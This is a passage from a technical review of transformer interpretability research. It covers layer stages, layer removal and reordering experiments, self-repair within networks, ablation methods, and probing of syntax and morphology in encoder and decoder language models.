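The midpoint has the best support because several different measures change there. For one of these, Lad and colleagues swapped layers in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared what each attention and MLP part added to the residual stream before and after the swap. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, a moved MLP's output resembled the usual output of the layer it had replaced more than its own usual output. In later layers, a moved MLP largely kept its usual output, which had little in common with its neighbours' outputs. This suggests that the layers shift from overlapping to more specialized work.

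In the second half of the layers, the attention outputs became dissimilar in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL's additional layers leave more room for redundancy, but the two models were also trained differently.

They also compared the layers' vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two layers agree about which inputs are similar. With $X$ and $Y$ for the centred vectors of the same inputs at two layers, its linear form is

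$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the vectors match apart from rotation and overall scale. Several models showed blocks of similar layers, which is evidence against completely even change across depth. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and would look similar even if they added very different things. The blocks also don't reveal what their layers compute, so the names of the stages have to come from other evidence.

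All these curves are averages. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may be processed differently. Such differences are likely, because Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens that the final prediction appeared much earlier when it was a determiner than when it was a content word. If half of all predictions settled at layer 5 of a 32-layer model and half at layer 25, the average between those layers would look like a half-finished prediction, even though no single prediction was half finished. Separate curves for different kinds of token would show whether the midpoint matters for all of them.

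### Other divisions and newer models

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* uses different markers and proposes three phases instead of four, called Mix, Compress and Refine. The middle phase begins at the depth where massive activations (extremely large values in the vectors of a few tokens) appear, and ends where they disappear. During this phase, attention sinks limit mixing between tokens and the vectors' entropy dips. The paper proves that a single token vector with a very large norm is enough to cause such a dip.

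These boundaries are easier to define than those of the four stages, because researchers can look for the same event in every model. But if a single token can cause the dip, it may be weak evidence of what the layers do with the rest of the text. The two accounts also describe attention differently. In the three-phase account, early layers mix broadly and late layers use heads that attend to precise positions, whereas Lad and colleagues found the strongest preference for nearby tokens in the early layers. Both could be right if early heads spread their attention over several nearby tokens and only a few late heads attend to exact positions, since an average over heads would hide those few.

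Later research extends the idea of stages to looped models, which run the same layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) reports that the repeated layers tend to go through stages much like those of an ordinary model, and repeat them on each pass. In many of the models studied, each layer's vectors approached a fixed point, and the behaviour of the attention heads became stable. If so, a layer's stage depends on its place within the loop rather than on how many layers the model has already run.

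The robustness that prompted the proposal is less general. *From Growing to Looping* swapped blocks of two layers and found that performance fell much more in a fully looped model than in an ordinary one, both on predicting the last word of a passage and on a task about assigning values to variables. A partly looped model held up better. Models can therefore show repeated stages and still tolerate reordering poorly, so robustness to swaps is not a reliable sign of stages.

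Tests on newer ordinary models have mostly covered only parts of the four-stage account. Garcia compared layers in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both slightly larger than any model Lad and colleagues used. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging layers and overwriting them gave different results for which layers the model could best do without. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the layers chosen by either test led to about the same loss. These results show that how much the choice of intervention matters can depend on the model, but the comparisons don't test whether either model goes through the four stages.

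## 2024–2026: removing, skipping and reordering layers

Earlier researchers had already found that a network can lose a layer and keep working, and the four stages proposed by Lad and colleagues are only one way to explain it. The layer may have done nothing useful, other layers may have done the same work, or later layers may have made up for the loss. The test may also have been too coarse to detect the damage. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which layers researchers removed, whether they retrained the model afterwards, and how they measured the damage.

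### From image classifiers to BERT

Robustness to layer removal first appeared in image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a network of 54 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running vector, as a transformer layer does. Deleting any single block after training hardly changed the network's accuracy, except that deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance.

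They explain the difference by writing out the sum. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

A signal can pass through each block or bypass it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand (the paper puts it at one in a million), yet the error rate stayed around 0.2, compared with 0.9 for random guessing among the ten classes. The error also grew smoothly with the number of blocks deleted or shuffled, much as an ensemble's error grows when separately trained networks are removed from it.

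The paths are not fully separate. Because $f_2$ is not linear, one can't split $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ into a part that went through $f_1$ and a part that bypassed it. The smooth decline is therefore better evidence for ensembling than the number of paths.

Training can also make a network robust to losing layers. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) skipped a random 20% of a transformer's layers at each training step, a method they call LayerDrop. They could then remove layers without retraining, and the shortened models did better than models trained from scratch at the smaller depth. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly when shortened the same way, so residual connections alone don't guarantee that a model can lose many layers at once.

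For encoder models, the main study is *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* by Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), who removed layers from the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and then trained the shortened models on seven language-understanding tasks. BERT lost about 2 points on average without its top four layers and 2.9 without its top six. XLNet lost only 0.2 and 1.8, respectively. Removing the bottom layers did the most harm in every model.

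The averages hide large differences between tasks. Removing BERT's top four layers lowered its score by 0.4 points on recognizing duplicate questions but by 8.6 points on recognizing paraphrases in news. On a textual-entailment task, the score fell by 5 points with two layers removed and did not fall with four removed, but the test set had only 277 examples, so 5 points amount to 14 answers.

The models could adapt during the additional training, so these results show what eight layers of BERT can learn to do, not what the intact twelve-layer model does. They agree with Voita and colleagues' finding that the top layers specialize in the original training task, since the new tasks don't require that specialization. The harm from removing the bottom layers is harder to interpret. Those layers may compute essential linguistic information, but removing them also leaves layer 5, for example, with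 raw embeddings as input, which it never received in its original training.

### Nine layers fewer in Llama2-7B

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed layers from decoder models without retraining them. To choose the layers, they gave each a block-influence score, which measures how much the layer turns the vector at each position:

$$BI_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_{\ell-1} \cdot x_\ell}{\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert \, \lVert x_\ell\rVert}\right]$$

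Each layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, so a layer that changes nothing scores 0. ShortGPT computed the scores on a set of books and removed the lowest-scoring layers, which were mostly in the upper half of the stack. The table shows three results for Llama2-7B after nine of its 32 layers were removed.

| Task | Intact model | Nine layers removed |
|---|---|---|
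| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene (HellaSwag) | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| Summarizing a news article (XSum) | 19.4 | 0.7 |

Removing the nine layers barely lowered the model's score on the exam questions, but it left the model unable to write a summary. When Men and colleagues replaced the missing layers with small MLPs and retrained the model, the summary score recovered only to 4.9. Removing ten layers from the 40-layer Llama2-13B did less damage, lowering its summary score from 23.5 to 17.6.

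A version of Llama2-7B with compressed weights shows the mismatch most clearly. Removing nine layers left its exam score at 43, while its perplexity on books rose from 8 to 41. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss per token rose by

$$\ln\frac{40.78}{8.03} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

Men and colleagues attribute the low scores of deep layers to pre-normalization, the usual design in which each layer rescales its input before processing it. In an untrained model with this design, the length of the residual stream grows roughly with the square root of depth while each layer's update stays about the same length, so later updates change the stream's direction less. An update of length 1 at a right angle to a stream of length 2 gives a score of 0.11, but the same update to a stream of length 10 gives 0.005. According to related work on a "Curse of Depth", described in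 *Void in Language Models* (2025), the growth can be exponential, and deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

However, a low score does not necessarily mean a small contribution to the output. The final normalization divides the whole sum by one number, so two updates of equal length count equally, whether they came from layer 3 or layer 30. The early update also influences all the layers above it. Sajjad and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT, where a cosine-based method selected layers 3, 5, 8 and 9 for removal and the shortened model did not perform well.

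The last layer is an exception. Deleting it raised Llama2-7B's perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only the layer's attention raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35. Men and colleagues regard this MLP as effectively part of the output classifier, which is consistent with late neurons acting directly on the logits.

### Exam scores and prediction loss

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, went further and removed layers, in some cases most of them, from seven decoders with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove $n$ layers, they chose the block of $n$ consecutive layers whose input and output vectors formed the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model with a short period of training on web text.

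Exam scores stayed flat over a wide range of layer removal, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The healed models' prediction loss instead rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, with no jump where the exam scores collapsed.

A shortened model can keep its exam score while its loss rises, because the score depends only on which answer ranks first. Suppose the full model gives the right letter a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. If the shortened model gives the right letter 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, it still answers correctly, but its loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92 nats. This change would not affect the top-token agreement that Lad and colleagues report either, but it would increase their KL divergence.

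In Llama-2-70B, scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems, declined with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that lower layers store knowledge and deeper layers serve more complex computations such as reasoning. The decline on GSM8K could also come from accumulated errors, because the model must write many steps to solve each problem. If pruning left each step 95% reliable, a ten-step solution would be correct only about 60% of the time, even if no step involved complex reasoning. Men and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse of summaries to accumulated errors.

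Gromov and colleagues tested this possibility by having the model write out its reasoning before answering exam questions, and the score still stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. This suggests that accumulated errors are not the whole explanation. The test is not conclusive, because a model can often choose the right letter despite faulty reasoning, while a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The intact model also scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when answering directly, so its score had less room to fall.

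### Shuffled and parallel layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compared removing a block of layers from the middle of the stack with changing the block in other ways. They tested the 32-layer Llama2-7B without retraining, and BERT-large after fine-tuning it on each task as usual. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful, averaged over benchmarks and block sizes.

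| Change to the middle block | What the model runs |
|---|---|
| Middle repeat | The centre layer's weights in place of every layer in the block |
| Skip | None of the layers |
| Parallel | All the layers on the same input, with their outputs averaged |
| Reverse | The layers from last to first |
| Random order | The layers in a shuffled order |
| Looped parallel | The parallel version, with its output fed back in, three passes in all |

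Reordering the layers thus did less harm than skipping them, as in the swaps by Lad and colleagues. Sun and colleagues conclude from the first row that the middle layers share a format for their vectors but perform different functions. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Repeating one layer many times adds up similar updates, and Sun and colleagues found that the vectors drifted away from their usual range, which alone could ruin the output.

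The parallel version has a related problem. If $M$ layers receive the same input $x$ and one averages their outputs, the result is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

so a single pass adds only one $M$th of the combined update. Feeding the result back in restores some of the missing size. This would explain why looping helped, and why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. The parallel version may therefore have done worse than the reversed one because its updates were too small, and not because running layers side by side loses more than running them backwards.

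Layer order mattered most for maths problems and science exam questions, and less for commonsense tasks such as HellaSwag. In one maths problem, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up the right calculations but multiplied 16.50 by 3 and got 50.50. Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the tasks that need little step-by-step reasoning, while Gromov and colleagues use it as a reasoning test, so its sensitivity to pruning is weak evidence about reasoning. Choosing a likely continuation, as HellaSwag requires, may depend more on precise probabilities than answering an exam question does.

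Robustness also varies between models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B tolerated changes less well, especially reordering. In Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, however, performance declined at similar rates as the share of skipped layers grew.

In BERT-large, too, performance declined gradually when the middle layers ran in reverse order. A strict pipeline could not work in reverse, because coreference would come before the parse it depends on. But fine-tuning could have adapted BERT to the new order, and the benchmark tasks, such as judging sentiment or paraphrases, may not need a parse. Running edge probes on a reversed BERT would test the pipeline more directly.

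### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Benchmarks show how much damage an intervention does, but not how layers depend on each other. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this dependence in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer $s$ and recorded how much the update of each later layer changed. With $u_\ell$ for the usual update of layer $\ell$ and $\bar u_\ell$ for its update without layer $s$, the effect is

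$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ does what it would have done anyway. They took the largest value over all positions in ten maths problems so that a connection used only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of many later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, but both affected the prediction of the next token about equally. The upper layers thus seem to be important but largely independent of each other. When Csordás and colleagues skipped an upper layer only at earlier positions, the predictions at later positions hardly changed, unless the skipped layer was one of a few at the very top. The upper layers apparently work on the current prediction and add little that later tokens use.

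At about the same depth, near the middle, updates also became smaller relative to the residual stream. They switched from mostly pointing against the existing vector, which suggests erasing, to mostly pointing along it, which suggests strengthening. From this point on, the logit lens began to approach the final output. These results come from a much larger model than those Lad and colleagues studied, and they agree with the paper's placement of the start of prediction ensembling at the midpoint.

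If a model solved a problem in steps within one pass, later steps would have to run in higher layers, so harder problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues summarized the layers' effects on later positions in a depth score, a weighted average of layer numbers like the centre of gravity in the BERT studies. More surprisingly, this score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples per level.

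This is weaker evidence against step-by-step computation than it looks. The score measures only effects on later positions, which the upper half of the layers barely influences anyway, so it would mostly miss additional work those layers do on the current token. Also, if an answer spells out its intermediate steps, each token needs only one of them, however hard the whole problem is. Csordás and colleagues also examined individual prompts with a different intervention, replacing one token's vector at one layer with an average. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers remained important until about the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with no sign that later operations used deeper layers. The results were less clear for a question that required two steps of reasoning.

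Small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems did use deeper layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models weren't also trained to predict the questions. A transformer can therefore learn to spread a calculation across its layers, but training on general text may do little to produce this behaviour. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly failed to produce it.

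*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the same approach to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It reports that the models under-use their depth regardless of size, training strategy or the demands of the task. It describes its measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, as somewhat unstable.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best match for a layer was usually the layer at the same relative depth. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar stretching between BERT-base and BERT-large. Joining word pieces, by contrast, took the same number of layers in Pythia models of different depths. These findings are compatible because joining occupies only the first few layers, so a map between whole stacks would hardly show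 it.

### Repair by later layers

The backup name movers in GPT-2 had already shown that a component can contribute a lot even when ablating it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this for whole attention and MLP layers, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and then how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

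One would expect the second number to be at least as large as the first, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. In most layers it was smaller. For example, after they ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. An invented case shows how the effects combine:

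| Component | Effect on the logit, intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | +3 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1 | +2 |
| Late MLPs | −2 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | +1 |

The layer had contributed 3 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1, so the repair restores 2. In the real model, the repair was also only partial on average. The developers had trained the model without ordinary dropout or random layer skipping, so training had not directly rewarded the repair.

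The late MLPs thus correct less when there is less to correct, like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 and the neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe. This response doesn't require a backup for replacing lost parts. The final normalization can have a similar effect, because removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization makes the other contributions larger.

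Some components do so little that the model doesn't need to compensate for their removal. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads that direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. In the models studied, these heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. Removing them left accuracy close to normal, while removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it.

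### Zeroing, averaging and resampling

The size of an effect also depends on what researchers substitute for the component they remove. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the right answer's logit on one prompt, and 1, 3 and 5 on three others.

| Replacement | What the layer then adds | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the other prompts | 3 | 2 |
| Output from one other prompt | 1, 3 or 5 | 4, 2 or 0 |

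Zeroing a layer's output also removes any constant part that the layer adds for every text. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the prompt. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only what is specific to the prompt, but the average can be a vector that no real text produces. For example, if a neuron's output is always 1 or −1, its average can be close to 0, a value that later layers have never received.

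Resampling, the third method, inserts a vector that the model does produce on another prompt, but that vector may carry misleading information. Replacing an attention output for a question about baseball with one for a question about hockey removes the evidence for baseball and may add evidence for hockey. Single results also vary a great deal, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. In the table, the three resampled results have a mean of 2, which equals the result of the averaging method. The two methods agree in this way for the direct effect on the logits with the normalization held fixed, but the responses of later layers can make their results differ.

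Lad and colleagues deleted layers by zeroing their outputs, which is equivalent to skipping them, so that the deletions would match their swaps. The deletion results may therefore partly reflect the loss of each layer's average output. Repeating the deletions with averages in place of zeros would show how much of the catastrophic effect of deleting the first layer comes from losing information about the text and how much comes from giving later layers vectors they cannot use. Garcia found that swapping and overwriting can identify different layers as dispensable, which suggests that the choice of intervention also matters in the middle of the stack.

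### Five readings of the same robustness

The explanations for why a model survives make different predictions about what else should happen.

| Reading | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | The whole output distribution stays the same, not only the top token |
| Commuting operations | Changing the order does little harm even where the updates are large |
| Ensembling | Damage grows smoothly with each further layer, and the other layers' outputs stay much the same |
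| Repair | Later layers change their output in a way that offsets the loss |
| Fine refinement | The top token usually survives, but the prediction loss rises |

Strict redundancy is the least likely general explanation, because Gromov and colleagues found that the loss rises steadily as layers are removed, even after healing. The weak links between layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B fit ensembling or fine refinement better. Repair clearly happens among the attention layers of the Chinchilla model, but it is unclear how much of the robustness to losing whole layers it explains. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, several layers could refine the same prediction independently while a later one corrects their sum.

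A model's robustness to losing a layer isn't enough to tell whether it works in stages or by gradual refinement, because the damage would be small in both cases. If layers 20 to 30 form a stage, the other ten can still do much of the stage's work when one is removed. If every layer instead makes a small improvement to one running prediction, removing a layer loses only that improvement.

Reordering is more informative, because stages have to run in sequence. Sun and colleagues reversed blocks centred on the middle of the stack, so each reversal moved upper layers below the midpoint and lower layers above it. If feature engineering had to finish before prediction ensembling began, even a moderate reversal should have made the benchmark scores collapse, but they fell gradually. This counts against a sharp boundary at the midpoint of Llama2-7B, though not against a gradual change in what the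 layers do. A cleaner test would swap pairs of layers that are equally far apart, some on the same side of the proposed boundary and some on opposite sides, and compare the rise in prediction loss. Maths problems would suit this test, since they were the most sensitive to order.

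## 2025–2026: testing the classical pipeline on decoder models

Removing or reordering layers shows how much a decoder depends on the sequence of its layers, but not whether it represents parts of speech before coreference. Testing that requires probes like those used on BERT, and the few results for decoders did not look much like a pipeline. *Derivational Probing* found that GPT-2 formed small phrases and whole clauses at nearly the same expected layer. In the five decoders Cheng and colleagues studied, syntactic and semantic probes began to do fairly well at about the same depth.

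### One study, two versions

In the broadest comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models: three encoders, 21 decoders and one encoder-decoder. The decoders range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Six of them are small models with the same design, each trained on a different language. Another twelve are six models in two versions, before and after instruction tuning. The study therefore covers fewer than 25 independent cases.

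The scope of the paper differs between versions. The October 2025 version, *Echoes of BERT*, probed eight tasks in English and reported the same order in BERT and newer decoders, with parts of speech and dependencies in the early layers, entity types and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations in the later layers. The April 2026 version, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only two properties of single words, in six languages. The claim that modern decoders follow the classical order therefore rests on the October version.

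That order agrees with the one Tenney and colleagues found in BERT about which stages come first and last. But it puts entity types and semantic roles together in the middle group, so it doesn't help determine their relative position, which is the least certain part of Tenney and colleagues' claim.

The objection of Slobodkin and colleagues also applies to decoders. Coreference and relations link expressions that can be far apart, while many dependencies link neighbouring words. An order from dependencies to coreference could therefore reflect context length alone. Ruling this out would require comparing the tasks on examples of equal context length, as they did for BERT.

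Edge probes have another problem in decoder models. A decoder's vector at "Toronto" can't reflect the later clue "pitcher", so the expected layer doesn't account for entity types that depend on such clues.

Suppose that in an encoder, entity typing gains 4 points at layer 1, 2 at layer 6 and 2 at layer 10. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 4 + 6 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 2}{8} = 4.5$$

If the gain at layer 10 comes entirely from later words, a decoder that is otherwise identical loses it, and the expected layer falls to

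$$\frac{1 \cdot 4 + 6 \cdot 2}{6} \approx 2.7$$

The decoder would seem to identify entities earlier, but it actually never resolves the hardest cases at that position. Coreference is affected less because a pronoun usually follows the name it refers to. The restriction could therefore widen the gap between the two tasks without any difference in how the models process them. Probing the last token of the sentence as well would show how many of the unresolved cases the decoder resolves later in the text.

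### Word identity and inflection

*Model Internal Sleuthing* examines two properties of a word, its lemma (dictionary form) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). "Walked" and "walk" share a lemma, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Li and Subramani trained separate probes for each property at every layer, using annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they used the vector at the last piece.

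The table gives approximate accuracies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Lemma | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, first layers | 0.8–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Linear probe, last layers | Much lower in most models, 0.3 in the encoder DeBERTa | 0.9–1.0 |
| MLP probe | Higher, with a less severe decline | Nearly the same as the linear probe |
| Linear probe, Turkish | Falls from 0.95 to 0.25 | 0.85–0.92 |

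Lemmas were easiest to read in layers 0 to 2 and became harder to read in later layers. This agrees with Voita and colleagues' next-token model, in which information about the input token also fell from layer to layer. But lemma scores stayed fairly high in the deeper layers of Pythia-6.9B, and scores for Russian fell only to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Li and Subramani treat the difference between the MLP's accuracy and the linear probe's as a sign of how the model encodes the lemma:

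$$\text{gap}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{MLP}}(\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{linear}}(\ell)$$

They conclude from it that deeper layers encode lemmas in an increasingly non-linear way. That is possible, but an MLP can also learn more from its labels than a linear probe can, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random tags. The linear probe may also have been weaker than necessary, because it was a regression onto zeros and ones with thousands of possible lemmas. A linear probe trained directly to classify might have closed part of the gap.

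Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real and on random labels, was near zero for lemmas. The task itself largely explains this, because a probe can learn most lemmas the same way it learns random labels, by recognizing the word form and memorizing that "walked" goes with "walk". Shared lemmas can help only with word forms missing from the training data. If 90 of 100 test words also occur in the training data in the same form, that leaves at most ten. Training the probe on "walk" and "walks" and testing it only on "walked" would show whether the model's vectors group the forms of a word together.

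Linear and MLP probes scored high on inflection at every layer. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored between 0.65 and 0.90 and did worse in deeper layers. A decision tree usually splits on one number in the vector at a time, so the decline may mean that inflection becomes spread across more of the vector. The model would then still encode inflection, but random forests would have more trouble extracting it.

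### A flat curve has no order

Li and Subramani write that their findings extend the hierarchical view of transformers beyond English, but their results for lemmas and inflection don't support this well. A hierarchy like BERT's requires properties to become readable one after another. In their results, both properties are readable almost from the start, and then one fades while the other stays.

Inflection is a poor test of the pipeline because a word's form usually shows it. The ending of "walked", for example, marks the past tense in any sentence. If a probe scores 0.93 on the embeddings and 0.96 at its best layer, the layers after the embeddings add only 0.03. Entity types posed a similar problem in the BERT studies. Testing only words whose inflection depends on context, such as "put", which can be present or past, would better show when the model works out inflection.

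Context length does not distort the comparison between the two properties, since every example concerns a single word.

The paper's abstract also treats the similar patterns across models as a sign that both properties matter for next-token prediction. Probe scores can't establish this, since Ravichander and colleagues could decode tense even from an encoder that didn't need it.

A linear probe may need only a small part of the variation between vectors to read a property. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for most of this variation at each layer. In some models, one or two directions in the middle layers captured nearly all of it, yet linear probes still read inflection there with high accuracy. The probes could hardly have distinguished many inflections using only one or two directions, so they presumably relied on the small remainder.

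The count is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that dimension peaks in the middle layers, for the same reason that it is compatible with Skean and colleagues' compression valley.

### Long and deep dependencies

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined which sentences syntax-tree probes get wrong on two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and on BERT-large. The basic probe reads tree distances from the vectors, as in *Derivational Probing*. The polar probe also uses the direction between the vectors to predict which word depends on which, and in what grammatical relation.

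In the syntax tree of "The mouse by the cat moves," the verb "moves" is one step from its subject, "mouse", and two steps from "cat". A good probe therefore has to place "moves" closer to "mouse", even though "cat" is right next to it in the sentence.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probes on English web text and then tested them on other web sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones. The artificial sentences let them change one factor at a time.

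| Factor | Example | Effect on the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between subject and verb | "The mouse quickly and silently moves" | A distance of three words lowers accuracy by about 0.4 |
| Depth in the tree, with subject and verb adjacent | "The cat that the fox chases moves" (tested on "fox chases") | Accuracy falls as more clauses are nested |
| How unexpected a word is | Varied words in sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves" | Small effects in opposite directions for the two words |

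The web sentences showed the same pattern. Links became harder to recover with distance and depth, and at a depth of 10 the trained probe did about as well as a baseline that used the raw vectors without training. Word predictability made little difference. Overall, though, the probes recovered far more links than the baseline.

Nouns between the subject and the verb also caused probe errors. The probes were less accurate when the noun beside the verb had the same number as the subject, as in the sentence about the mouse and the cat, than when it didn't. A mismatch in number seems to have helped rule out the wrong noun, so some of the tree structure the probes appear to recover may be number agreement.

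The study by Diego-Simón and colleagues examines distance more directly than the other recent decoder studies. They used layer 16 in all three models, which earlier work had found best for dependencies, so the study does not show where syntax falls in the order of layers. Layer 16 is halfway up the two 32-layer decoders but two thirds of the way up the 24-layer BERT-large.

The low scores on long links therefore have at least two possible explanations. The models may resolve such links only in higher layers, as Jawahar and colleagues found for agreement in BERT when more nouns came between subject and verb. Or the models may never represent long links as short distances, however well they handle the sentences. Running the same probes at every layer for each distance separately would help distinguish between these explanations. If the best layer rose with distance, context length would account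 for much of any pipeline-like order in decoders. If accuracy on long links stayed low at every layer, the probe would be the more likely cause.

This probe is also more restricted on decoders than on BERT, because the vector for "mouse" is already fixed at every layer when a decoder reaches "moves". The decoder can move the two vectors closer together only by adjusting the one at "moves", whereas BERT can adjust both.

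### Readable syntax and correct grammar

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntactic probe scores with grammatical behaviour in 32 models. It measured behaviour with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here." A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Models with better probe scores did not reliably do better on these pairs.

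For each sentence pair, the study also checked whether the probe found the link that determines which sentence is grammatical, here the one between "keys" and the verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical one. In most models, one check succeeded and the other failed for about 40% to 60% of pairs.

That figure depends heavily on how often each succeeds overall. If the probe succeeds with probability $a$ and the model with probability $b$, and the two are unrelated, the expected share of mismatches is

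$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

With a probe that is right half the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives 50%. But the share would still be 40% if the model were right every time the probe was, which is the closest match these scores allow. A mismatch rate in this range can therefore occur even when the connection is strong. The comparison across models doesn't have this weakness and is the better reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability.

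Even a perfect connection between probe results and behaviour would not show at which layer a decoder uses the information. It might form the right link at layer 10 and use it at layer 25, and a minimal pair tests only the final output. Finding the layer would require altering the link at each layer and measuring how the model's preference changes. Elazar and colleagues did something similar for parts of speech in BERT.

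### The two accounts compared

With both kinds of evidence now available for decoders, one can set the classical pipeline beside the four stages of Lad and colleagues.

| | Classical pipeline | Four stages of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly BERT and related encoders, with decoders added in 2025 | Decoders from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Training objective | Mostly predicting masked tokens | Predicting the next token |
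| Measurement | How well probes recover linguistic labels for words in the text | Damage from altered layers, attention to nearby tokens, probes for word sense, intermediate predictions and the output weights of neurons |
| Unit of depth | An average or best layer for each task | A region of layers, roughly as a share of the total depth |
| Causal evidence | Removing a property from BERT changes its predictions, but the most sensitive layers don't follow the pipeline order | Patching supports the joining of word pieces, and single circuits support later steps, but the boundaries rest mostly on correlations |
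| What would count against it | With context length held equal, the tasks have no stable order across models | With each kind of token measured separately, the changes at the boundaries disappear or occur at unrelated depths |

In both accounts, models process local information before information that depends on more of the text. In BERT, probes label easy words in the lowest layers, and longer or more ambiguous examples take more layers. In decoders, many early heads attend to nearby tokens, and probes for facts about a name improve over many later layers. This agreement is not very specific, because the first layer has only embeddings to work with, and any computation that needs the result of combining them has to come later. Peters and colleagues had already found a similar order in recurrent and convolutional networks.

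Both accounts also describe depth as a percentage of a model's layers, which suits most comparisons between smaller and larger models. Joining word pieces is the exception, so a percentage can be misleading for the first stage even if it is right for the rest.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from using "early" both for when information is available and for when the model combines it. Li and Subramani find lemmas most readable in layers 0 to 2, but this does not require any processing by the model, because the embedding of a whole-word token already identifies the word. Tenney and colleagues likewise had most parts of speech right at layer 0. Busigin and Pinter instead locate an operation, the joining of word pieces, in the second block of Llama2-7B, and they could transfer it from one run to another.

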